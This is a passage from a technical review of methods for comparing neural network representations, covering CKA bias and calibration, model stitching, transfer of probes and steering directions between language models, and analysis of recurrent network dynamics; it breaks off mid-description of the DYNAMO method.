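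Wu and colleagues tested how well measures separate families of vision models, and the order was different again. Procrustes distance scored 2.96, well behind RSA and CKA, and PWCCA and SVCCA came last with 1.55 and 1.02. As with linear predictivity, a low score on this test doesn't make them bad measures of shared information.

### Scores that arise by chance

All these tests compare one score with another. A single score, such as a CKA of 0.5, means little unless we know what unrelated representations would score, which is surprisingly high for wide layers.

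The chance level of linear CKA is easy to calculate for random data. Let X and Y be unrelated matrices, each with n rows and d columns of independent standard normal numbers.

1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages n. There are d² entries, so ‖YᵀX‖² averages nd².
2. Each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, and its own square averages n(n + 2). Each of the d(d − 1) other entries has an average square of n. The total, ‖XᵀX‖², averages nd(n + d + 1), and so does ‖YᵀY‖².
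3. Dividing the first average by the second gives

CKA ≈ nd² / nd(n + d + 1) ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of 100 units therefore score about 0.09, and two unrelated layers of 1,000 units score about 0.5. Lowering the wider pair's score to 0.05 would take about 19,000 inputs. Real activations usually vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the chance score. A layer of 1,000 units that varies about equally in 50 directions, and hardly at all in the others, behaves roughly as if d were 50.

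CCA has the same problem, but worse. For the same random data, its mean squared correlation averages d/(n − 1), which is about 0.1 for the narrow layers and 1 for the wide ones. Measures based on neighbours depend much less on width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that if each input has k neighbours in each layer, unrelated layers share a fraction k/(n − 1) of them on average. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01, however wide the layers are.

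### Removing the bias from CKA

CKA's chance score comes from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold each input's dot product with itself. These entries are always positive and average d, so the n diagonal products add about n × d × d = nd² to the numerator, which is the amount in step 1. The off-diagonal products average to zero.

Debiased CKA leaves the diagonals out. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero and then centres the remaining entries with a formula adjusted for the missing ones. For a table with entries aᵢⱼ,

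ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (row sum)/(n − 2) − (column sum)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) for i ≠ j

and ãᵢᵢ = 0. The rest of the calculation is the same. Unrelated representations now score about 0 on average, and individual scores can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much the bias in CKA matters when data are scarce. They compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. As controls, they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to another, and separately replaced the recordings with random numbers. Ordinary CKA gave high scores to the random numbers. For MEG recordings, it gave the shuffled data the same score as the real data. Debiased CKA gave both controls scores of about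 zero and showed no similarity between the networks and the MEG data. It showed a small similarity for fMRI, which is slower than MEG but has better spatial detail. In the fMRI data, early layers matched early visual areas and later layers matched later ones only after debiasing.

When there are more units than inputs, a published CKA score is therefore hard to interpret without a shuffled control. An updated version of Kornblith and colleagues' paper included a correction for the bias, but some researchers still use the biased form.

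### Calibrating any measure by shuffling

Debiased CKA fixes one measure. Gröger and colleagues turned the shuffled control into a correction that works for any of them:

1. Compute the score s for X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that its inputs no longer correspond to those of X, and compute the score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Sort the 201 scores, including the original, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. Unrelated representations exceed it at most 5 per cent of the time.
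4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. Identical representations still get a score of 1. In simulations with up to 4,096 inputs and 2,048 units, raw scores for unrelated data rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero and real similarity remained detectable.

A separate problem is that deeper models can appear more similar only because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models should correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Even if no pair is related, the highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

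Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best doesn't solve this. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, ten independent pairs would produce at least one false alarm 40 per cent of the time. The real rate still rises with the number of pairs, but more slowly, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, recompute every pair, and keep the highest score. Repeating this shows how high the best score gets by chance, which is the right comparison for a reported best score. When they applied this to vision and language models, much of the apparent convergence in CKA scores disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

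The method assumes that any pairing of the inputs would be equally likely if the representations were unrelated. This assumption fails when inputs come in clusters, such as frames from the same video, and the researcher then has to restrict the shuffling. A calibrated score above zero shows only that two representations are related, and the reason may be uninteresting.

### Outliers and shared inputs

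One such reason is a handful of extreme inputs. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that moving a subset of the inputs can change CKA a great deal. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari's group also showed that someone can deliberately raise or lower the score without changing what the network does.

One extreme input can change CKA greatly. With 1,000 inputs and 100 uncorrelated units of variance 1, a typical input is about 10 from the average. If an input at the average is moved by 300 in a direction that the next layer gives no weight, the network's outputs don't change and the other 999 inputs keep their arrangement, but CKA between the old and new layers is only about 0.11. If the same input is moved that far in two unrelated layers, CKA between them rises from 0.09 to about 0.97. Recomputing CKA without the few most extreme inputs takes little compute and can catch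 this problem.

Similarity among the inputs can also make networks look alike. Two photographs of snow have similar pixels, so almost any network, even an untrained one, will tend to place them close together. Shuffling doesn't correct for this because it destroys this shared structure too. In 2022, Tianyu Cui and colleagues proposed a correction for CKA and RSA that uses regression to remove the part of each representation's similarity table predicted by the similarity of the raw inputs. This can also remove real similarities between networks, such as a shared reliance on brightness. Reporting the score with and without the correction seems better than choosing one.

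The choice and number of inputs also affect the measured similarity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly sampled photographs from ImageNet and found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 photographs. Even with 30,000, a version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbours varied slightly more.

### Too few units

Having too many units for the number of inputs raises similarity scores by chance, but recording too few of a network's units lowers them. The second problem mostly affects neuroscientists, who can record only a small sample of the cells in a brain region. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units of equal variance, and a researcher compares the whole layer with 25 of its own units. With plenty of inputs, CKA is only √(25/100) = 0.5.

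In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) explain the effect through principal components. A small sample preserves the strongest components fairly well, but mixes the weaker ones together until they no longer resemble those of the full population. To correct for this, the researchers assume that the components' true variances fall off according to a power law, estimate the rate of decline, and calculate how much mixing to expect. The correction can recover only the leading components, because the sample contains too little information about the rest.

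People who study artificial networks can avoid this by using every unit. But the result is a reason to distrust comparisons that sample a few units to save memory, and especially comparisons between brain regions with different numbers of recorded cells.

### Simple features take up most of the space

Even with perfect data, a similarity score may mostly reflect the features that are easiest to learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature had its own output, so neither mattered more to the task.

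But in the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one. A researcher seeing that plot would probably conclude the network was doing something much simpler than it was.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features by adding or subtracting the average difference between inputs with and without a feature. This changed the network's answer about that feature but not its answer about the other, unless the shift was extremely large. Changing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift, so that feature's low variance didn't mean it was unimportant.

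The order of learning explains part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features, which narrowed but didn't close when the networks learned the hard feature first. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. It can work out whether a sum is odd, for example, through various intermediate patterns, and measuring only the feature itself misses the variance these patterns take up. Once the researchers counted every pattern of the four inputs, the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

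The bias doesn't always favour the simplest feature. ResNets trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn. The preference reversed when the picture contained three objects. So researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming that its direction is always the same.

The consequences can be severe for comparisons between networks. Suppose network P represents an easy feature with variance 9 and a hard one with variance 1. Network Q represents only the easy feature. Network R computes both but learned them in the opposite order, and has variance 1 for the easy feature and 9 for the hard one.

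| Comparison | Features in common | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Easy only | 0.99 |
| P and R | Both | 0.22 |

CKA ranks the network that lacks one of the features far above the network that has both. CCA would give P and R a score of 1, but the tests above show that it has serious problems of its own. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) makes the same point about RSA and principal components, which lead researchers to focus on only some of the features a system uses.

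### What a comparison should report

A reader needs to know the number of inputs and units, how the researcher built the matrix, and whether any rescaling came first, because these details can determine the result. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared English sentences with their Italian translations inside DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. CKA and two other measures all showed the most similarity in the middle layers. But when the researchers joined the activations of the last 20 tokens into one long vector, CKA also showed very high similarity in the first layers, where the other two showed little. Joining the tokens makes the representation 20 times as wide, so chance similarity may partly explain the high CKA.

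The score also needs reference points. Shuffled inputs give the chance level, and if the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, the same selection must apply to the shuffled scores. An untrained network of the same design shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs. Two trained networks that differ only in their random start show how high a score to expect. A CKA of 0.6 is relatively high if those two networks score 0.65, but low if they score 0.95.

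It's also worth using at least two measures that ignore different things, such as debiased CKA and a neighbour-based measure, and repeating them on new samples of inputs, with the most extreme inputs removed, and with the largest principal component removed. If the conclusion depends on one of these choices, the researcher should say so. The researcher should also report how often the networks' outputs agree. If the conclusion depends on a feature, even one that accounts for little variance, the researcher should test by intervention whether both networks use it.

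## Joining parts of different networks

Stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's late layers and tests how well the combination performs. This shows how well the second network can use the first network's activations, whereas a similarity measure only compares the activations of the two networks.

### How stitching works

Take two trained networks, A and B, and choose a layer in each.

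1. Keep A's layers up to the chosen one and B's layers after the chosen one, and freeze their weights.
2. Put a small map S between them, so that an input x gives the output B_late(S(A_early(x))).
3. Train only S, usually on the task that B performs.
4. Measure the combined network's error on new inputs and subtract B's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

If B gets 5 per cent of test images wrong and the combined network gets 7 per cent wrong, the penalty is 2 points.

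The map is necessary because the order of units in each network is arbitrary. When Lenc and Vedaldi, who introduced stitching, joined two networks without a map, the combined network misclassified more than 99 per cent of ImageNet images. In the first section's example, one network gave three photographs the activations (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), another gave them (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 4), and both output 2, −2 and 5. The second network's next layer, with weights 3 and −1, would turn the first network's activations into 3, −2 and 8. If S is the matrix A from that example, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the outputs are again 2, −2 and 5.

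S is usually one matrix plus a constant vector. In a convolutional network, the same matrix applies at every position in the image, so joining two layers of 64 channels takes only 4,096 weights and 64 constants. In a transformer, the same matrix applies to every token.

A more powerful map could learn the task by itself, and good accuracy would then be little evidence about network A. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) checked for this by using a network with random weights as A. The penalty was high in later layers, as it should be. It was low in the first few layers, where CKA also rated the random network as similar to the trained one, so a low penalty there is little evidence about A. When they retrained all the layers after the join instead of training only a small map, the test could fail to distinguish a trained network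 from a random one.

The result depends on the task because S can discard anything that B's late layers don't need, including real features. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer. If the layer has ten independent units with the same variance as the noise units, CKA between the old and new layers is only about 0.10, but a stitching map can ignore the noise without hurting performance.

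Whether two networks can be joined also depends on the direction. Suppose A's layer represents an animal's species and B's represents only whether there is an animal. A map from A's layer can give B's late layers the information they need, but no map from B's layer can recover the species for A's late layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, from 2026, therefore proposes a score that is high only if a suitable map exists in both directions.

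### Networks with different starts, objectives and data

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched the early layers of three networks into AlexNet. One was trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places, and one on a mixture of the two. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that each combination got wrong. AlexNet alone got 43 per cent wrong.

| Joined after | ImageNet network | Places network | Mixed network |
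|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

The early layers were nearly interchangeable, whatever photographs the network had trained on. By layer 5, however, the places network cost 22 points.

Bansal and colleagues extended the test to several convolutional designs and a vision transformer. Stitching together two networks that differed only in their random initialization added at most about 3 percentage points of error at any layer. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

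Bansal and colleagues then varied the training objective. Self-supervised methods learn a representation from unlabelled images and use labels only to train a final linear classifier. Stitching each of three such networks into one trained on ImageNet labels carried a penalty of at most about 5 points. They also tested poorer labels on CIFAR-10. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects was as good as the first half of a standard network. So was the first half of a network trained with half its labels randomised. Only fully random labels made the first half worse.

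Training on more data improved a network's early layers and left them compatible with the later layers of a network trained on less. Replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000 improved its accuracy. The better network could instead have learned features that the weaker one couldn't use. Early layers from wide networks also improved narrow networks, but not vice versa.

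Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently found that networks trained from different random starts could be stitched together in three convolutional designs. On ResNet-20, a trained map recovered nearly all of B's accuracy at most layers. The worst join, after the first convolutional layer, kept 80 per cent of B's accuracy.

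Csiszárik and colleagues also found that training from a random starting map sometimes got stuck, while starting from the map that best reproduces B's activations worked consistently well. Bad maps were therefore probably part of the reason Li and colleagues got such poor results with linear maps in later layers.

### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal and colleagues computed CKA for many of the same networks, and the two methods often gave different answers.

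| Networks compared | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | Varies, as low as 0 | Penalty of at most 3 points |
| With and without labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.9 | Penalty of at most 3 points |
| Trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images | As low as 0 | Better front improves the weaker network |
| Quarter and double width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wide front improves the narrow network |

One reason is that CKA favours high-variance directions, which may not be the ones the later layers depend on. Csiszárik and colleagues showed this by limiting the map to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Accuracy was higher with directions learned by training on the task than with the directions that explained the most variance.

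They also stitched a network to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, then trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the answers right. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 between stitched ResNets, but accuracy hardly changed. A network's late layers can therefore work well with activations quite unlike their usual ones, which is a problem for using stitching to judge similarity.

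The two methods are related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. Under the theory's assumptions, high alignment can therefore guarantee that stitching works well, but stitching may also work well when alignment is low.

Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching partly because its results fit the intuition that successful networks learn similar representations. This is a weak reason, since they were testing that intuition.

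### Activations that B never produces

Training S on the task rewards correct outputs, however S obtains them. In the example with three photographs, the map with rows (0, −2) and (0, 1) also gives exactly 2, −2 and 5. But it passes on the activations (0, −2), (0, 2) and (0, −5). If the second network's layer ends in a ReLU, its activations are never negative, so it could not have produced (0, −2) or (0, −5).

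Direct matching chooses S differently, by making its output as close as possible to B's own activations on the same inputs:

min average ‖S(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖

In the example, this recovers the map with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares the two approaches on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. The first test checks whether each layer is found to be more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. The second repeats Kornblith and colleagues' test of finding the corresponding layer in another network. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

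| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on the task | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time for the ResNets, which have 8 blocks each, and 8.3 per cent for the transformers, which have 12. Stitching trained on the task often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. In *Model Stitching* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues had reported a related oddity, that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even with a late layer joined to a much earlier one.

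To find the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases the detectors could completely separate the activations produced by task-trained maps from B's own, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. Even some maps that joined a layer to itself, and so started out perfect, came to produce unusual activations during training. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its activations looked normal.

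The self-matching test is a little unfair to stitching, because when several layers all give nearly full accuracy, tiny differences decide which one ranks first. For the same reason, though, the accuracy of a task-trained stitch can't show which layers are most alike, which is what many researchers want from a similarity measure.

Balogh and Jelasity also adapted Ding and colleagues' tests of whether a measure's distances follow differences in probe accuracy. The accuracy of direct-matching stitches had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 across two architectures, three datasets and two kinds of test. Correlations for Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had found the most consistent, ranged from 0.99 to not significant. This makes direct matching a strong candidate for comparing image classifiers, though it was poor at finding corresponding layers in separate transformers.

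### Networks that rely on different features

Direct matching may not be enough if the two networks reach the same answer from different evidence. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built networks that were certain to do so. They gave images of handwritten digits a different background colour for each digit, so that either the colour or the shape was enough to identify the class. They then trained one network on images where only the shape predicted the label, and another on images where only the colour did.

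When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which both clues agreed, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone at all five layers they tried. A front trained on plain patches of colour without digits also worked.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the map only on plain patches of colour, using a back trained on grey digits. The back was about 99 per cent accurate on its own task, and the stitched network named the digit assigned to each colour with 100 per cent accuracy. They also replaced the front network with ten random vectors, one per class, made thousands of noisy copies of them, and stitched these into the shape network with full success.

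The final classifier of a ResNet-18 receives 512 numbers per image. Ten random points in a space that large are almost certain to be in general position, so multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector can send them to any ten places, including places where the classifier gives the desired answers. Smith and colleagues also report successful stitches between a network trained on birdsong and one trained on ImageNet.

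Defenders of stitching can reply that it was only meant to test whether one representation can replace another. Hernandez and colleagues take roughly this view, and argue that representations with similar uses must encode similar information in some sense. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines that sense precisely. Training the map with the usual classification loss is equivalent to minimising the usable conditional information, which is what B's representation adds, for a given kind of map, about the labels once A's is known. When colour and shape predict the label equally well, neither adds anything to the other, so stitching correctly shows that they are equivalent for this task.

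That defence works, but it gives up the broader claim that successful stitching shows networks have learned the same features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tries to repair the method instead. It attributes the failure to stitching not accounting for the changes each network ignores, and proposes a version that does. In the digit example, changing the background colour doesn't affect the shape network's answer, but it would change the answer of a stitched network whose early layers come from the colour network. Testing on images where shape and colour indicate different digits should therefore expose the difference.

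Researchers also disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity take it as evidence that two representations are not functionally similar, since even a map allowed to produce unusual activations couldn't make the join work. Smith and colleagues object that training may have failed to find a good map. A failure is stronger evidence of dissimilarity if it recurs when training starts from several different maps, including the one from direct matching.

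### Joining networks without training a map

Direct matching needs no gradient descent, since linear algebra gives the best map from a sample of inputs. Balogh and Jelasity used 100. A method called relative representations, which Luca Moschella, Valentino Maiorca and colleagues introduced in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), needs no map between the networks at all. It describes each input by how similar it is to a fixed set of anchor inputs a₁, …, aₖ:

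r(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₖ))]

Here h(x) is the vector of the layer's activations for x, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input has the activations (3, 4). The input's relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). If another network has the same activations but rotated by 90 degrees and doubled, the anchors become (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the input becomes (−8, 6), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8.

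To stitch networks this way, researchers train the late layers on relative representations from one network, then replace the early layers with another network's and use the same anchors. The late layers need no further training if the two networks arrange inputs at similar angles. But stretching one direction changes the cosines. If the second network instead triples the first unit's activation, the input's relative representation becomes (0.91, 0.41). The cosine also discards length, so inputs with activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same relative representation.

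Moschella and colleagues suggest replacing the cosine with other functions to ignore other differences, and say the choice of anchors needs more study. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis, brings together 14 methods based on known correspondences between inputs. Their uses include transferring policies between reinforcement-learning systems and aligning brain scans of different people who saw the same stimuli.

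No map is trained to make the join succeed, so a good result can't come from a map that has learned to exploit B's late layers. But a good result still doesn't show that the two networks use the same features. If one network sorts digits by colour and another by shape, both would place an image near the anchors of its own class, so their relative representations could be very similar.

### Moving probes and steering directions between language models

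If a simple map relates two language models' activations, it should also carry over tools that researchers built for one of them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this on pairs of models of different sizes from the same family. They trained two maps together, one from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger model's and one back:

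up(h) = hP_up + b_up and down(h) = hP_down + b_down

The maps were trained to reproduce the other model's activations, and mapping an activation up and then down had to roughly recover the original. This is a form of direct matching, because the training loss didn't include next-token prediction. The table shows the prediction loss of each model and each combination, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller front, larger back | Larger front, smaller back |
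|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. That seems generous for some pairs, because a rise in loss from 2.36 to 3.28 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens instead of 11. Giving the smaller model better early layers never improved it, although this did help in Bansal and colleagues' image networks. That may be because the map was trained to imitate the smaller model's activations rather than to improve its predictions.

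Individual directions need only part of the map. Adding a steering direction v to the smaller model's activations h changes the mapped activations by

up(h + v) − up(h) = vP_up

so the constant cancels out. For steering, Chen and colleagues multiplied the direction by the matrix, rescaled it to length 1 and set its strength again in the new model. They tested directions that make Gemma 2 answer in another language, on 163 prompts that didn't ask for one. Transferred directions worked about as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

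Probes did better. When Pythia 160M's activations were mapped into the smaller Pythia 70M's activation space, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was, without retraining, about as accurate on average as one trained on Pythia 160M. The map therefore preserves the information the probes use.

Chen and colleagues also transferred whole sparse autoencoders from a smaller model to a larger one. The transferred autoencoders were much worse than ones trained on the larger model, partly because their directions can't span its wider residual stream. But training further from them cut the computation needed to reach a given quality by 30 to 50 per cent on the Pythia pair.

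In the GPT-2 models, features for sentence structure, such as one active on the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for more specific meanings, which a smaller model's dictionary would lack.

All these models shared a tokenizer and training data with their partners, so the results may not extend to unrelated models, although there is some evidence that they can. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) aligned late layers of independently trained language models with linear maps and reported CKA scores between 0.595 and 0.881. The flattery direction that Jiralerspong and Bricken translated from Llama to Qwen is more direct evidence, because it changed Qwen's behaviour as intended.

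Even a successful transfer can hide a difference in how the models work. One feature in GPT-2 small makes an attention head attend to the token that marks the start of the text, which in effect switches the head off. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still switched one head off this way, but it also switched another head on, and Chen and colleagues don't know why.

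## Mapping whole populations of networks

Stitching and similarity measures compare two networks at a time. To study hundreds, researchers usually compute a distance between every pair, then draw a map with one point per network. The map can show whether the networks group by architecture, training data or accuracy.

N networks form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 networks and about half a million for 1,000. Multidimensional scaling, a common way to draw the map, represents each network as a point and arranges the points so that the distances between them match the measured ones as closely as possible.

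### Distances that fit on a map

Points on an ordinary map obey the triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), but many similarity scores violate it when converted to distances. Suppose networks A, B and C have one unit each, and the correlation between units is 0.87 for A and B, 0.87 for B and C, and 0.5 for A and C. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives distances of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.5. No map can place A and C 0.5 apart if both are 0.13 from B. Taking the arccosine of each correlation instead gives angles of about 30, 30 and 60 degrees, which can be placed as distances along a straight line.

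Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a general recipe for distances that obey the rule. They choose a set of changes to ignore, G, and compute

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖, over all T in G

This works if every change in G preserves distances, G also contains its inverse, and combining any two changes in G gives another. Reorderings of units qualify, and so do rotations and reflections, which give Procrustes distance. Arbitrary invertible matrices don't, because they can stretch the representation. To ignore these stretches too, Williams and colleagues first rescale each representation so that it varies equally in all directions, then rotate. The resulting distance is the arccosine of the average CCA correlation. Partial rescaling gives distances between the Procrustes and CCA versions, which stabilize with fewer inputs than the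 CCA distance.

Violations occur in practice. Williams and colleagues used recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain and 2,000 image networks from a public collection. They compared representations using a regularised form of one minus the average correlation. Among the brain regions, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were part of at least one violation. For the first layer of the image networks, about 10 per cent of 100,000 sampled pairs were.

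Even with a proper distance, two-dimensional maps of these data were highly distorted, so any cluster on a flat map is worth checking against the original distances. About 20 dimensions were enough to keep 95 per cent of the distances within roughly 5 per cent of their true values for the brain regions and 10 per cent for the networks. The 20-dimensional coordinates also predicted the image networks' test accuracy moderately well, even when they came from the first layer, which has the same design in every network.

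### One network as a path

The same distances can describe how a single network transforms its input. *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) treats the pixels, each layer's representation and the correct labels as points, and the network as a path from the pixels towards the labels. Its main distance is the arccosine of CKA. CKA scales each layer's table of similarities between inputs to length 1, so every representation lies on a sphere and the distance is an angle.

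The shortest route from pixels to labels is an arc. If the angle between them is Ω, the point a fraction t of the way along is

[sin((1 − t)Ω) G_pixels + sin(tΩ) G_labels] / sin Ω

where each G is a centred and scaled table XXᵀ. The nearest point on this arc to a given layer measures the layer's progress, and the angles between successive steps measure how straight the path is.

Suppose the pixels and labels have a CKA of 0, which puts them 90 degrees apart. A layer halfway along the arc between them has a CKA of 0.71 with both. A layer with a CKA of 0.5 with both is just as far along, but it is 60 degrees from each end, so a path through it is at least 120 degrees long.

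Lange and colleagues compared wide and deep residual networks, as well as four VGG convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The change in representation from one layer to the next differed in both size and direction between the wide and deep networks.

### Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent network applies the same function F at every step, so its hidden state moves according to a fixed rule, like a physical system. To study that rule, researchers look for fixed points, which are states that F leaves unchanged when the input is held constant. They start from states the network actually visits and use gradient descent to reduce ‖F(x*, h) − h‖², where x* is the constant input. Near a fixed point h*, the network is approximately linear:

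hₜ ≈ h* + J(hₜ₋₁ − h*)

J holds the derivatives of F at the fixed point. If repeated multiplication by J shrinks every small displacement to zero, the state returns to h*, and the fixed point is stable. If some displacements grow, the state moves away in those directions.

A single unit with the rule hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The derivative is 2 at 0, so small displacements from that point double at each step. At the other two points it is 0.17, so small displacements quickly die out. The unit therefore settles at 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the sign of its starting value, and stores one bit. A second network might store the cube of this value. It would pass through different states and have fixed points at 0, 0.88 and −0.88, but it would still have one unstable point between two stable ones.

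In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked whether trained networks also differ in geometry but share this arrangement. For each of three tasks, they trained up to 2,880 networks, combining four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four regularisation strengths and 30 random starts.

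In one task, each network had to remember the latest +1 or −1 on each of three inputs. A map based on SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. The researchers then found each network's fixed points. There were typically eight stable ones, one for each combination of three bits, with unstable ones between them. The researchers started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. This gave a graph of fixed points connected by transition probabilities, and the graphs were very similar across architectures.

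The results were less uniform when the networks had to add up one noisy signal and ignore another. All of them kept the running total along a line of approximate fixed points, but plain recurrent networks used one direction for the addition, while more elaborate architectures spread it over several. The map of fixed points still grouped the networks by activation function. SVCCA did worse on this task, where it could rate a trained network as more similar to an untrained one than to a trained one with a different activation function.

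The graphs can be compared only when the networks have the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore discarded the networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10 per cent of the population. These networks are the most likely to have learned a different solution, so the agreement among the rest somewhat overstates the agreement across the whole population.

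Dynamical similarity analysis, which Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need fixed points. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes the version it used to map a set of trained networks. For each network, it fits a matrix A that predicts the next state from the current one, hₜ₊₁ ≈ Ahₜ. The distance between two networks is then

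d(A_X, A_Y) = min ‖A_X − CA_YC⁻¹‖, over all rotations and reflections C

Suppose one network keeps 90 per cent of its first unit's activation at each step and 50 per cent of its second unit's. Its distance from a network with these two rates swapped is 0. Its distance from a network that keeps 90 per cent for both units is 0.4, even if the two networks start from identical states.

This version is limited because one matrix is a crude model of a nonlinear network. For example, no matrix acting on the state alone can reproduce the three separate fixed points of the tanh unit. More recent proposals include a faster method (*Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, 2025) and one based on conjugacy (*Beyond DSA*, 2026). Two systems are conjugate if an invertible change of variables turns one's rule into the other's, as cubing does for the two one-bit networks.

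### DYNAMO: one network that imitates many

Cotler and colleagues' method, DYNAMO, trains one additional network, the meta-model, to imitate all the networks being studied instead of comparing them in pairs. Each of the N original networks, or base models, has an update rule Fₙ and an output rule Gₙ. The meta-model has its own rules, F̃(θ, x, h) and G̃(h), and takes an extra input θ that determines which base model it imitates. The vector θₙ learned for base model n is its model embedding, and these embeddings are the points on the map.

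The meta-model's hidden state h̃ₜ can have a different width from a base model's hidden state hₜ, so each base model also gets a learned map Vₙ from one to the other. The loss has two parts:

L_hidden = average over t of ‖Vₙ(h̃ₜ) − hₜ‖²

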